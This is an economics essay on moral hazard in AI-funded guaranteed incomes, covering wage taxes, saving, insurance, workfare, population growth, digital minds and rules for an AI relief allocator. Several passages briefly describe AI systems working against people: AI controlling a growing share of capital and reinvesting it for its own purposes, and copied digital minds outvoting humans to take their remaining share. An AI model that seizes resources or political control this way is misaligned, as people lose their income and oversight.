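If machines could deliver parcels, wire houses and nurse the sick, it might hardly matter whether people worked or learned a trade. Moral hazard is a problem because others pay part of the cost of a person's choices, and highly capable AI might make that cost too small to worry about. This argument is largely right for paid work, provided that machines become capable enough, but it is much weaker for some other choices.

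### What an idle hour costs other people

Suppose the government taxes wages at 30% and the driver works 100 fewer hours in a year. If an hour of her work produces $30 and she is paid that much, she gives up $2,100 in take-home pay and other people lose $900 in tax. If machines become so cheap that an hour of her work is worth only $1, other people lose $30. Even if she gave up all 2,000 of her hours, they would lose $600, compared with $18,000 at the higher wage.

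An income floor also becomes less of a problem. If the payment falls by a dollar for every dollar a recipient earns, her taking 100 hours off costs other people everything she would have earned, but at $1 an hour that is only $100.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. Governments now limit taxes and transfers partly because these discourage work, and that concern fades as earnings shrink. The paper also shows that as nearly all income goes to capital, the most a government can raise by taxing wages falls towards zero as a share of output. Wage taxes then couldn't pay for a guarantee, but people who stopped working wouldn't endanger it either.

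Abundance can also remove the waste in the earlier saving example, where the recipient spent her 100 at once because saving would have reduced what the provider gave her later. If the provider has at least 200 later instead of 100, it gives her at least 100. She would then save nothing even if that payment were fixed regardless of her savings, so the prospect of rescue no longer changes her decision.

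### When human work would lose its value

The labour share, the part of total income paid for human work, is a poor guide to what an idle hour costs. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) puts it at 57% in the United States. Suppose it fell to 10% while output per person rose tenfold. Average pay would still be about 75% higher, so the driver's 100 hours off could cost other people nearly $1,600 instead of $900. That would be a smaller part of a much larger economy, but the dollar cost of idleness becomes trivial only if wages collapse.

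Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, work out when the labour share would fall to zero. In their model, production needs both physical capital, including computers and robots, and instructions from people or AI. Neither is of much use without the other, and AI improves faster than people do.

If AI remains a tool, the labour share settles above zero because people are still essential. The same happens if AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others. People move into the remaining tasks, which pay well because they limit total output. The labour share falls towards zero only if AI can do every essential task. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of physical capital, because computers and robots are the scarce inputs.

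The argument from abundance is weaker when machines can do most essential tasks but not all of them. If machines can build 1,000 houses a week but a human inspector has to approve each one, an hour of the inspector's work might be worth $300. At a 30% tax rate, an inspector who took 100 hours off would then cost other people $9,000 in tax. Better machines can therefore make idleness more expensive until they can do the last essential task.

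ITIF doubts that the labour share will fall far, since it has dropped by an average of only 0.1% a year over 73 years. It calculates that tax revenue would fall below its starting level only if the share dropped to about 52% in a single year, and that economic growth would make up that loss by the second year. The historical record is reassuring about machines that help workers or replace some of them, but it is weak evidence about machines that could replace all of them, because there have never been any.

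### Work that may stay human

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Anton Korinek (2024) lists eight reasons why people might still have jobs after machines can do everything. He expects four of them to fade: machines take time to build and spread, some skills aren't written down, people distrust machines, and the law reserves some jobs for humans. The other four may last longer. People may want human company from a therapist or a childminder, human athletes and performers, and human clergy, and someone has to judge whether AI systems are acting as people want. Korinek gave the same list in a June 2026 talk at the Bank of England, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026).

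Most work still done by people doesn't create much moral hazard. Someone who wants a human therapist can offer enough money to persuade one to work. The price may be high because therapists also have a guaranteed income, but that is an income effect, and the buyer can decide whether the service is worth it. Overseeing AI is different because everyone benefits from it and nobody has much reason to pay for it alone. A government would have to pay enough to attract people who were already comfortable.

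Korinek's talk also raises the question "should work be mandatory?" Korinek and Lockwood cite a result that making help conditional on work is desirable only if work has benefits that people fail to take into account. Without such benefits, a requirement could do a lot of harm for little return. Suppose the driver's work is worth $1 an hour and she values an hour of free time at $10. Making her work 100 hours would raise $30 in tax and leave her $930 worse off, because she would earn $70 after tax but lose free time worth $1,000 to her.

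There may be benefits of that kind. Her colleagues might miss her company, or she might underestimate how lonely she would be without a job. But a choir or a sports club might provide the same companionship with less burden, and officials would have to know who was misjudging their own interests. A work requirement is hard to justify once the work has little value.

### Before the machines arrive

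The driver has to make her choices before she knows how far automation will go. Korinek's 2024 paper describes several possibilities from a model developed with Donghyun Suh:

- In the baseline scenario for AGI, machines can do all work within 20 years. Wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete.
- In a faster scenario, automation takes five years and the collapse starts in the third.
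- In a third scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but some tasks still need people. As capital accumulates, labour becomes scarce again and wages recover.

The third scenario is the most dangerous for someone who relies on abundance too early. If the driver dropped her electrical course during the collapse, she could lack the skills to benefit from the recovery. Other people would then support her for longer, when her work would have had value.

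Saving raises a similar problem. If she stops putting aside her $3,000 a year and abundance arrives in five years, she will have saved $15,000 less, which may not matter. If it takes 20 years, she will have saved $60,000 less, before interest. If she fell ill in the nineteenth year, someone would have to decide whether to rescue her. Whether Musk's advice not to save is sound therefore depends on when abundance comes as well as whether it does.

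### Health, danger and skills

Free medical treatment gives people only a little less reason to look after themselves, since they still suffer the illness. If AI makes treatment cheap, other people will also pay less for one person's carelessness. But a careless person could still infect her neighbours, or need a donated kidney that somebody else was waiting for.

Reckless behaviour towards others is a more serious problem, because more output can't bring back someone who dies in a crash. Abundance could also weaken some deterrents. A $500 speeding fine is 1.25% of an income of $40,000 but only 0.125% of an income of $400,000. If the law also stops courts from seizing guaranteed income, a person with no other assets can injure someone and pay nothing. Governments could respond by making fines rise with income or taking away licences, but they would have to do so deliberately.

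Skills are an intermediate case. Korinek expects AGI to make most of the skills that employers now pay for obsolete, in which case the driver's ignorance of wiring would do little harm. Education would keep its civic value, because citizens would still need to understand what AI was doing to their society, and follow arguments about it, to supervise AI and debate how to govern it. The benefits of that learning go mostly to other people, so a guaranteed income doesn't make up for a lack of it.

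### Land and rank

Korinek argues that AI will not end scarcity, because some things will still have a price above zero. Computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. Land is limited, and so are original artworks such as the *Mona Lisa*, which people value partly because owning one confers status.

Suppose 1,000 homes overlook a beach and 10,000 households want one. With a flat grant, a household has to give up something else to pay for the view. If the government instead covers whatever rent people can't afford, nobody has a reason to live somewhere cheaper, and landlords can raise rents at public expense. Machines that build houses for almost nothing don't solve this, because they can't build more seafront. But land may be a modest problem at first. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 5% of income goes to natural resources,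 a share that has been fairly flat.

Standards of need may also rise with wealth. Suppose a government brings anyone who has lost everything up to half the average income. That means paying $30,000 when the average is $60,000, and $300,000 when it is $600,000. The rescue takes the same share of output in both cases, but someone who gambles and loses receives ten times as much in the second. Abundance makes rescue cheap only if the provider's standard for a decent life rises more slowly than the economy grows. That may never happen if the provider is unwilling to let anyone fall far behind their neighbours.

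### Who watches the payments

People who live on a guarantee depend on the government, company or AI that pays it, but each person has little reason to check what the provider is doing. Suppose the driver could raise everyone's grant by a hundredth of a cent by spending ten hours a year reading budgets and going to meetings. In a country of 300 million people, her effort would be worth $30,000 in total, but she would receive only a hundredth of a cent, so she doesn't do it.

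Voters already face this problem, but a guarantee funded by AI could make it worse. People who pay no tax may be less likely to notice waste, and people whose work nobody needs can't threaten to strike. The owners of capital, however, have a lot to gain by watching closely. Growiec and colleagues point out that these owners would have an incentive to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than output.

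Recipients might not object to a grant that shrinks as a share of output, because they would still be getting richer. In Korinek's baseline scenario, the economy eventually grows 18% a year. If the grant grew 10% a year, it would more than double in eight years, but its share of output would halve in about ten.

Growiec and colleagues also describe an economy in which AI systems control a growing share of the capital and reinvest the proceeds for their own purposes. This would affect human incomes in the same way as foreign ownership. Output could rise sharply while the part that reached people shrank towards nothing. Neglecting the institutions that prevent this would do more harm in a rich automated economy than it does now, because people would have no wages to fall back on.

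### More people to provide for

Even very fast growth can't support a generous guarantee if the number of claimants grows faster. The amount available per head changes each year by

(1 + growth of resources) ÷ (1 + growth of claimants) − 1.

If resources grow 30% a year and the number of claimants doubles every year, the amount per head falls 35% a year (1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65). A grant of $20,000 would shrink to about $2,300 in five years. If the number of claimants grew only 1% a year, the amount per head would rise 29% a year.

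In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin made the classic argument about unlimited claims on a shared resource. He described herdsmen who share a pasture. Suppose there are ten of them, and an extra animal is worth $100 to its owner but does $150 of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only $15 of the damage, so he adds the animal. The others reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

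Hardin applied this to children in a section headed "Freedom To Breed Is Intolerable" (Econlib, 2006). He argued that if every family had to live on its own resources, the public would have no interest in how many children people had. Collins explains in *Population and the tragedy of the commons* that Hardin saw the welfare state as another commons, since parents could have children at other people's expense.

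If a guarantee pays for each child, parents necessarily don't bear the whole cost. But that argument also depends on parents having many more children as a result, which cash trials have begun to test.

Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, studied births in the Texas and Illinois trial. The payments had no clear effect on how many children people had or on whether they wanted to become pregnant. Official birth records rule out an increase of more than 0.02 children per participant, and surveys rule out more than 0.03. That excludes a rise in births of more than about 15%. Positive pregnancy tests rose by 1.6 percentage points, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Krause and colleagues note that the pilot in Chelsea, Massachusetts, found a rise in pregnancies.

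These trials are a weak test of Hardin's fear, because the payments were temporary and didn't increase when a participant had a child. If the driver's guarantee paid $20,000 a year for every person from birth, another baby would raise her household's income by $20,000. Nobody has tried a guarantee like this. Still, births respond slowly. In a country where births add 1.2% to the population each year, a 15% rise in births would increase that to about 1.4%, far less than 30% growth in resources.

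The danger is greater over centuries, though there would be plenty of time to notice it. A group that grew 3% a year would be about 1,600 times larger after 250 years, and resources on a finite planet couldn't grow 30% a year for nearly that long.

### Claimants that can be copied

Digital minds could remove that delay. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machines that are conscious and have interests. Nobody knows whether such machines are possible, but if they are, anyone with enough hardware could copy one almost instantly. Copies could soon vastly outnumber people, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that the copies' claims for support would be "effectively insatiable".

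Suppose every mind is entitled to $1,000 a year, and it costs $600 to create a digital mind and run it for a year. A company could charge the new mind its whole grant for computing time and make $400, even if the mind produced nothing anyone wanted, so it would have a strong incentive to create more. This is a pure case of moral hazard, because the company decides how many claimants there are while everyone else pays for them.

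Equal treatment makes the problem harder. If all minds get the same payment, it could be enough for a digital mind but too little for a human to survive on. Directing money where it does the most good could be worse for people. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, as Shulman and Bostrom suppose, using it for digital minds would provide 120 times as much life. One could reply that fairness means meeting each being's needs, even when human needs cost more. That would protect people from a low equal payment, but the money would still run out if the number of minds had no limit.

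Shulman and Bostrom think it might be a grave injustice for a government to refuse digital minds any support, if the minds matter as much as people do. They suggest limiting reproduction instead, and argue that this need not be discrimination. If people could make a baby every few minutes by tipping garden waste into a machine, the welfare system would soon go bankrupt, and governments would surely restrict the practice, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to put up enough money in advance to support the child. It would be fair to apply the same rules to digital minds.

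Permits and deposits stop people from creating claimants at others' expense. Another approach is to give each group or family line a fixed share, so that new members reduce only what others in their own group receive. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. In an economy a million times larger than today's, that 0.01% would be a hundred times the world's current output.

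Such a bargain would be hard to keep. If every copy of a digital mind could vote, they would soon be able to outvote people and take the remaining 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind might have to share its vote with its copies, and that people might create digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. The second idea raises the question of whether it is acceptable to design someone to consent.

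The table sets out how far abundance would remove the problem for each kind of choice.

| Choice | Does the incentive remain? | Does it still cost other people anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Working less, once machines can do every essential task | Yes | Very little |
| Working less, while some tasks still need people | Yes | Yes, and more for each hour where human work holds up production |
| Saving less | Hardly, if the guarantee is generous and certain | Yes, if abundance comes late or the guarantee fails |
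| Neglecting one's health | Partly, though people still suffer the illness | Less as treatment gets cheaper, except for infections and scarce organs |
| Endangering others | Yes, and fixed fines deter people less | Yes, in lives and injuries |
| Not learning | Yes | Little for obsolete job skills, but a lot for the ability to oversee AI and vote sensibly |
| Living in scarce places | Yes, if help rises with rent | Yes |
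| Gambling in the hope of rescue | Yes, if rescuers compare people with their neighbours | Yes, perhaps the same share of output as now |
| Not watching over institutions | Yes | Yes, and more as people come to depend on them |
| Having more children | Possibly, if each child brings a full grant | Little while resources grow quickly |
| Copying digital minds | Yes, if each copy brings a payment | Yes, potentially the whole guarantee |

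## Choosing the terms of the guarantee

Even amid abundance, people who expect a rescue can still gamble, go uninsured or spend their money early. Economists have proposed many ways to limit the resulting cost while making sure that nobody goes without. All of them have drawbacks, which sometimes fall on the people who most need help.

### Paying everyone the same

Someone who saves keeps all her savings under a flat grant that the government never claws back. The usual objection is that such a grant is expensive. If 10 of 100 households earn nothing, 30 earn $15,000 and 60 earn $40,000, an income floor of $20,000 costs $350,000 a year, because it pays $20,000 to each of the 10, $5,000 to each of the 30 and nothing to the rest. A flat grant of $20,000 costs $2 million, and $1.2 million of that goes to the households earning $40,000.

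Targeting has its own drawbacks. Currie and Gahvari (2023), in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, a survey first published in 2008, point out that targeted programmes may miss some of the people who need them. They also describe "notches", where someone who earns a little more loses a whole benefit. Until 1987, American mothers on welfare who earned slightly too much lost both their cash payments and their public health insurance. Notches may matter less than theory suggests, since one study they review found that even very steep ones had little effect on how much people worked.

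*Governmental Transfers Can Reduce a Moral Hazard Problem* (Glazer and Kondo, 2010) uses the case of a donor who supports two people to show that a flat grant can also stop recipients from competing to look needy. Suppose a relief fund has $10,000 and divides it so that both people end up with the same amount. If each has saved $8,000, each gets $5,000 and ends up with $13,000. If one has spent everything, the fund gives that person $9,000 and the saver $1,000, and both end up with $9,000. The spender has enjoyed an extra $8,000 but ends up only $4,000 poorer, because the saver has lost the other $4,000.

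Capping a relief budget protects taxpayers but doesn't remove recipients' incentive to spend. If 100 people shared a capped fund divided according to need, anyone who saved an extra dollar would end up only a cent better off. Paying each person a fixed $5,000 removes this incentive, because saving no longer reduces what they receive. In Glazer and Kondo's model, the government can pay slightly less than a private donor used to give and still leave both the donor and the recipients better off. A much smaller payment may achieve nothing, because the donor cuts private gifts by the same amount and recipients still save too little.

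### Training instead of cash

A transfer in kind is help given as goods, services or insurance instead of money. People usually justify it on the paternalistic ground that recipients would spend cash badly. Bruce and Waldman (1991), in *Transfers in Kind*, offer a different reason. As Currie and Gahvari explain it, people who can get benefits for as long as they are poor have too little reason to invest in escaping poverty, because they pay for the investment but lose their benefits if it succeeds.

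Suppose a man earns $10,000 a year under an income floor of $20,000. A $12,000 course would raise his earnings next year to $30,000. Assume for simplicity that the benefit lasts only that year. The course would add $20,000 to his earnings but only $10,000 to his income, because without it the government would have topped up his earnings by $10,000, so he won't pay $12,000 to take it.

If the government gives him $12,000 in cash, he spends it on other things and needs the top-up next year. The government pays $22,000 in total, and he has $12,000 now and $20,000 later. If it gives him the course and $5,000 in cash, it pays $17,000, and he has $5,000 now and $30,000 later. He is $3,000 better off and the government saves $5,000. The government can prefer the second option without thinking him foolish. If it could commit to refusing the top-up, he would have good reason to buy the course himself.

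The remedy depends on the training being useful. Currie and Gahvari report that job training programmes typically produce only modest gains, perhaps because most are short and superficial. AI adds the risk that a skill loses its value before the student finishes the course. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the nature, timing and size of AI's effects on the American economy as highly uncertain. Officials choosing courses today could therefore easily choose badly, leaving recipients without either the cash or a useful skill.

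Many in-kind transfers also work much like cash. Most American families on food stamps get less than they would spend on food anyway, so the stamps free up money for other things. In-kind transfers reduce later rescues only if they give people something they would otherwise go without and can't easily sell.

### Insurance bought for the recipient

*Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (Coate, 1995) applies similar reasoning to insurance. If the government gives poor people cash, they may go uninsured and rely on private charity after a loss. The government can avoid this by giving them insurance instead of cash.

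Coate's argument holds even if the government can commit to refusing help, because it can't commit everyone else to do the same. Suppose the government puts an AI in charge of relief and makes it impossible for the AI to pay for uninsured fire losses. The delivery driver might still choose not to insure because she expects her neighbours, a church or a rich stranger to pay.

In her case, the government could replace the $20,000 in cash with $19,600 and a fire policy worth $400. She would probably have bought the policy herself if she had expected no rescue, so she would lose little except the chance to have somebody else pay. The harder problem is that a policy covers only the losses it lists. No insurer will promise to repay her gambling losses, and few would cover a failed business.

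### Compulsory saving and limits on borrowing

A government can also make people save or insure with their own money, as many pension schemes do. This costs the government very little, but it takes choices away from people who would have made good ones. Suppose the driver has to put $3,000 into a locked account that pays 5% while she owes $3,000 on a credit card at 20%. The account earns her $150 a year and the debt costs her $600, so she is $450 a year worse off than if she had paid off the card. A locked pension is worth even less to someone who is dying. Such rules can also be hard to keep in place. The US Congress dropped its insurance requirement for farmers after a year.

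Compulsory saving achieves little if people can borrow against what they will receive later. Someone who borrowed $307,000 against a $20,000 grant, as the driver could in the earlier example, would have almost nothing left to live on for 30 years. Trammell and Ho suggest that a government might limit such borrowing and point out that Americans already can't borrow against their social security. If lenders have no legal way to collect from the grant, they have little reason to lend against it.

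Trammell and Ho also raise the obvious objection to giving people capital they can't freely sell: people could instead receive cash and buy shares if they want to. One answer is that many people might save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state to look after them. Another is that if most people sold their shares, a few owners could gain undue political power. A sale could then harm others even if the seller never needed rescuing.

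Both limits would hurt people with good reasons to borrow or sell, such as a young couple buying a house. A government could compromise by letting people pledge a quarter of the grant, or $5,000 a year. At 5% interest over 30 years, that would repay a loan of about $77,000, and lenders could not claim the remaining $15,000 a year.

### Leaving part of each loss with the person

Insurance that covers every dollar of damage gives people less reason to prevent it. Suppose a yearly check of the driver's wiring costs $50 and halves the chance of a $20,000 fire, from one in fifty to one in a hundred. The check prevents an average of $200 of damage a year. With full cover, her insurer gets that whole benefit. With a deductible, she pays the first part of any damage herself, but if the deductible is $1,000, the check saves her only $10 a year. The deductible would have to be more than $5,000 for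 the check to save her more than it costs. She may have the wiring checked anyway, since a fire could kill her.

A guarantee exists largely for people without savings, who can't come up with $5,000 after a fire. If they receive a lifelong grant, the government could repair the house immediately and recover the owner's share by deducting $100 a month from the grant. A $6,000 deductible would take five years to repay, and the owner would still receive $18,800 a year. This would give people with no other assets a financial reason to be careful without putting their whole income at risk.

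The government would need to cap these deductions, or several unlucky years could use up most of a person's grant. But once someone reached the cap, further losses would cost them nothing, so the original incentive problem would return.

### Making help harder to claim

Governments have long made poor people work for relief. *Workfare versus Welfare* (Besley and Coate, 1992) distinguishes two reasons. A work requirement might screen out people who don't need help, or it might deter people from choices that lead to poverty.

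In the screening argument, a government wants to bring everyone up to a minimum income as cheaply as possible but can't see what people earn. Suppose the minimum is $400 a week. Some people are paid $10 an hour and work 30 hours, so they are $100 short. Others are paid $20 an hour and earn well over $400. If the government offers $100 to anyone who claims to be poor, everybody will claim it.

Now suppose the government offers $200 for ten hours of work on a public project. People paid $10 an hour give up ten hours of their ordinary work, so they lose $100 in wages, gain $200 and reach the $400 minimum. People paid $20 an hour would lose $200 in wages, so they have no reason to claim. The government pays each poor person twice as much as before but pays nobody else. Its weekly bill falls from $10,000 to $4,000 if 20 people in 100 are poor, but rises to $12,000 if 60 are.

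Besley and Coate assume that the public work produces nothing useful, so the ten hours are wasted. Screening also works less well as the two wages get closer. If AI pushed the higher wage down to $14, the government would have to demand 25 hours and pay $350, which would save money only if fewer than about 29% of people were poor. The case for requiring work is weaker still if officials can see what people earn, as an AI administrator probably could.

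The deterrent argument calls for much harsher treatment. A few hours of compulsory work deter nobody, because claimants do less of their ordinary work. To deter people, the government has to make claimants work more than they would have without any help. English workhouses followed this logic after 1834. Besley and Coate accept that the argument doesn't make sense if a government cares about how well off people are and not just their incomes.

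Besley and Coate acknowledge that some people can't work but can't easily prove it, such as those with bad backs or some mental illnesses. A work requirement may drive these people away while they are still in need. Besley and Coate also note that topping up wages would weaken both arguments for a work requirement, because it helps the poor while encouraging them to earn.

Making a benefit deliberately inconvenient to claim screens people in a similar way. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) analyses what economists call ordeals, which are long waits and other burdens that benefit nobody directly. Eyal and Herlitz quote Nichols and Zeckhauser's example of one person who would gain 100 units of welfare from a transfer and another who would gain 10. An ordeal that reduces each person's welfare by 11 units keeps the second person away, while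 the first still gains 89.

An ordeal improves targeting only if it mainly deters people who don't need the aid. In an Indonesian field experiment reported in *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues found that villages where people had to apply for aid ended up with much poorer beneficiaries than villages that used the existing system. But moving the application site further away deterred rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. They estimated that waiting times would have to rise drastically, for example by tripling to nine hours or more, to improve the selection noticeably. Paperwork may stop working as an ordeal if anyone can have an AI assistant fill in the forms.

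A flat grant goes to everyone, so it needs neither work requirements nor ordeals such as queuing. They might still help decide who gets extra support, but the people claiming it include many of those least able to stand in a queue.

### Flat grants and support for displaced workers

So far the case for a flat grant has rested on how recipients behave. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, look at the firms that replace workers with AI. Workers spend part of their wages on these firms' products, so each layoff reduces sales. The firm that lays someone off keeps all the cost savings, but its rivals suffer most of the lost sales. All the firms therefore automate more than is good even for their own profits.

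One of their illustrations has seven firms. If a person does a task for $100 and AI does it for $30, automation saves $70, minus the cost of fitting AI into the firm's work. That cost is $1 a task for the first 1% of a firm's tasks, $2 a task for the next 1%, and so on. A worker who loses $100 in wages recovers $30 from a new job or from benefits, so their income falls by $70. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, so sales fall by $35, and each firm bears $5 of this. Each firm therefore automates until fitting in AI costs $65 a task, which happens at 65% of its tasks. If the firms could agree to maximise their joint profits, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%.

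The table compares policies using the same figures. More support for displaced workers means that they recover $65 of each $100 instead of $30.

| Policy | Share of tasks that firms automate | Share that would maximise joint profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| More support for displaced workers | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Tax of $30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

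A basic income doesn't change a firm's decision to automate, because it raises the firm's sales by the same amount either way. Support for displaced workers leads firms to automate slightly more, because layoffs then hurt their sales less. The policy still helps because displaced workers keep spending, which cuts the excess from 30 percentage points to 15. Severance paid by the firm reduces automation, because it also lowers what the firm saves from each layoff.

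These results come from a deliberately simple model in which AI cuts costs without increasing output. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when they relax this and several other assumptions, but they caution against applying their result to every kind of basic income. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

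The model also leaves out workers' choices, which is where moral hazard would arise. Unlike a flat grant, benefits that replace most of a lost wage give people a reason to stay unemployed. Combining a flat grant with a tax on automation would deal with both incentives, if the government could measure automation well enough to tax it. This would still be hard on people who have just lost a job. If the driver loses her $40,000 wage, she gets the same $20,000 as a neighbour who is still working. Extra support for a fixed number of months would replace some of her lost income without giving her much reason to stay out of work for years.

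### When the number of claimants can grow

One remedy already mentioned is a fixed share for each family line. Suppose a couple and their descendants receive a fund of $1 million that pays out 4%, or $40,000 a year. An only child would eventually get the full $40,000, while four children would get $10,000 each. Other people pay nothing extra, however many children the couple have.

But the four children, who made no decision, would be the ones living on $10,000. A government unwilling to leave them poor would top up their incomes, and parents who expected this would have no reason to have fewer children. The Samaritan's dilemma would then return a generation later. For human children, it seems better to pay each one a full grant and accept the cost, because birth rates change slowly and the government would have decades to adjust. Requiring parents to pay a deposit first would allow only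 richer people to have children legally.

Deposits make more sense for digital minds, if such minds ever exist and have a claim to support. If running one copy cost $600 a year, a $15,000 deposit earning 4% would support it indefinitely. The maker would pay the deposit, so the new mind would start life with its support already funded.

It is hard to decide how to treat copies whose maker never paid. They are no more to blame than the fourth child, so switching them off would punish the wrong party. A government could support them and fine the maker, but a maker with no assets could create 10,000 copies and leave other people with a bill of $6 million a year. The limit would therefore have to apply before the copies were made, perhaps through controls on computers that could run so many minds.

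### One household under three designs

Suppose a woman lives alone on a grant of $20,000 a year and owns a small house that would cost $100,000 to rebuild. Each year there is a one in 250 chance that a fire will destroy it. Renting somewhere similar costs $8,000 a year. She spends whatever she can get and buys no insurance unless someone makes her.

In the first design, the government pays cash, allows borrowing against the grant and rescues people after a loss. Suppose a recipient borrows $100,000 at 5% over 30 years and spends it on travel. The repayments take about $6,500 a year, which leaves her $13,500. When her house burns down, the government rebuilds it for $100,000 and pays $8,000 for a year's rent. She has lost almost nothing, and a neighbour who paid for insurance every year would have ended up in much the same position.

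The second design also pays cash and allows borrowing, but the government promises never to rescue anyone. She borrows and spends as before. After the fire she pays $8,000 in rent out of her remaining $13,500, which leaves her $5,500 a year for food and everything else until she repays the loan. The government pays nothing extra if it keeps its promise. If it rescues her anyway, the result is the same as in the first design, except that people who believed the promise have paid for insurance they didn't need.

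In the third design, lenders can't collect from the grant, so she has no loan to spend. The government also insures her house. The policy covers rebuilding and a year's rent, with a $6,000 deductible, and at a fair price it costs $408 a year. She gets the remaining $19,592 of her grant in cash. After the fire, the policy pays out $102,000 and the government advances the other $6,000, which it takes back at $100 a month. She therefore lives on about $18,400 a year for five years.

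| Design | What she has to live on in the year after the fire, after rent and debts | What the government pays after the fire, beyond the grant | Government's average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash with rescue | $13,500 | $108,000 | $20,432 |
| Cash without rescue | $5,500 | Nothing | $20,000 |
| Protected grant with insurance | $18,400 | $6,000, which she repays | About $20,000 |

The third design leaves her best off after the fire and costs no more than the second, but she never got her $100,000 of travel. If she was young and healthy when she would have travelled and is ill now, she may reasonably think the government made the wrong choice for her. The first design avoids both hardship and compulsion, and the extra cost over the second, only $432 a year on average, might look like a fair price for that. The extra cost would rise if people chose to live in more dangerous places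 because they expected free rebuilding.

Insurance wouldn't help if she had sold the house and gambled away the money. But under the third design she would still have the full $20,000 a year, because she couldn't have pledged it and would no longer have a house to insure. The government could find her a home for $8,000 a year, take the rent directly from her grant and leave her $12,000. She would bear the whole loss from the gamble without becoming homeless. But if she also needed nursing care that cost $50,000 a year and no policy covered it, the grant would be too small to pay for it, and someone would have to decide whether to give her more.

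## Specifying the AI that allocates

The woman who sold her house, gambled away the money and now needs $50,000 a year of nursing care would be a hard case for any provider. If an AI has to decide, its designers must settle beforehand whether it judges her case individually or follows a rule. They must also decide what it may find out about her, what it is trying to achieve and who can overrule it.

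### Choosing acts or choosing policies

Suppose an AI runs a relief fund for 1,000 people. Over ten years, 10 of them will lose everything through bad luck. If people know that the AI rescues anyone in trouble, another 50 will lose everything by gambling. A rescue costs $50,000, and the AI values the harm of leaving someone without help at $200,000.

An AI that chooses the kindest act each time will rescue all 60 people, because each rescue costs $50,000 and leaving someone unrescued does $200,000 of harm. The total cost is $3 million. If the AI never rescued anyone and this deterred all 50 gamblers, the harm to the other 10 people would total $2 million, so choosing the best act each time gives a worse result by the AI's own standard.

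An AI that compares whole policies needn't be harsh, though. If refusal deterred only 40 of the 50 gamblers, 20 people would go without help and the harm would be $4 million. Refusal is better only if it deters more than 45 of the 50. The evidence on floods and farms suggests people seldom respond so strongly, although the relief in those cases was often small or uncertain.

Even when refusal is the better policy, it is hard to carry out, because refusing someone who has already lost everything can't undo the gamble. Decision theorists study a similar difficulty in a story named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a selfish traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish motorist who reads faces very well offers a lift to town for $1,000, which the traveller can pay only on arrival. Once in town, the traveller will have no selfish reason to pay.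 A traveller who foresees this can't honestly promise the money, so the motorist drives away.

A traveller who follows updateless decision theory survives. Wei Dai invented the theory, according to *Updateless Decision Theory*. It defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, judged by the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything. Suppose the traveller values survival at $1 million and the motorist judges promises correctly only 60% of the time. A traveller who would pay gets a lift 60% of the time, worth $599,400 on average after the $1,000 payment, while one who wouldn't pay gets a lift 40% of the time, worth $400,000. The updateless traveller therefore pays because that is the better policy, even though the payment itself brings nothing.

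An AI that reasoned this way could refuse a rescue, or go on paying a grant it would rather cut, without anyone forcing it to. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines several arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against its present preferences. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, treats the idea as acting on the commitments one would have wanted to make, but admits it isn't yet clear what that means. For a relief fund, those commitments depend on when one imagines making them. Refusing gamblers may look like the best policy before anyone has gambled, but by the day someone switches the AI on, thousands of people may already have gambled under softer rules.

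The commitment can work even if it is imperfect. Ao and Wu extend their model of "moral" AI by letting users occasionally bypass the restriction on it. The commitment stays credible if the chance of bypass is small, but not if bypass is certain. Similarly, the household in the flood insurance example still bought insurance when relief was uncertain. A rule against rescue can therefore allow some exceptions, as long as people can't predict who will get them. Ao and Wu assume that bypasses happen at random, but if the AI always makes an exception for people who tell a particular kind of story, more people will tell it.

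### Background rules

In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), a writer on AI risk, describes two dangers for people who receive help. The help can be so strong that their choices no longer affect what happens to them, or it can seem so reliable that they stop using their own strength.

In one of the essay's examples, an AI's goal is for a person to have at least $1 million. It predicts that the person will earn $999,750, so it gives them $250 and leaves. Another AI gives everyone $1 million and lets them keep whatever they earn. The table shows what people with different earnings end up with under each AI if the first one always predicts correctly.

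| Person earns | Total with the AI that tops up to $1 million | Total with the AI that gives everyone $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The first AI gives the hard worker much less but interferes more, because nothing that person does changes the total they end up with. The two AIs differ in the same way as an income floor and a flat grant. Paying a grant early normally protects it from claw-back, but an AI that predicts how hard the delivery driver will work can reduce her grant before she starts. If the AI running the guarantee can predict effort well, the rules therefore have to prevent it from basing payments on either predicted effort or actual earnings.

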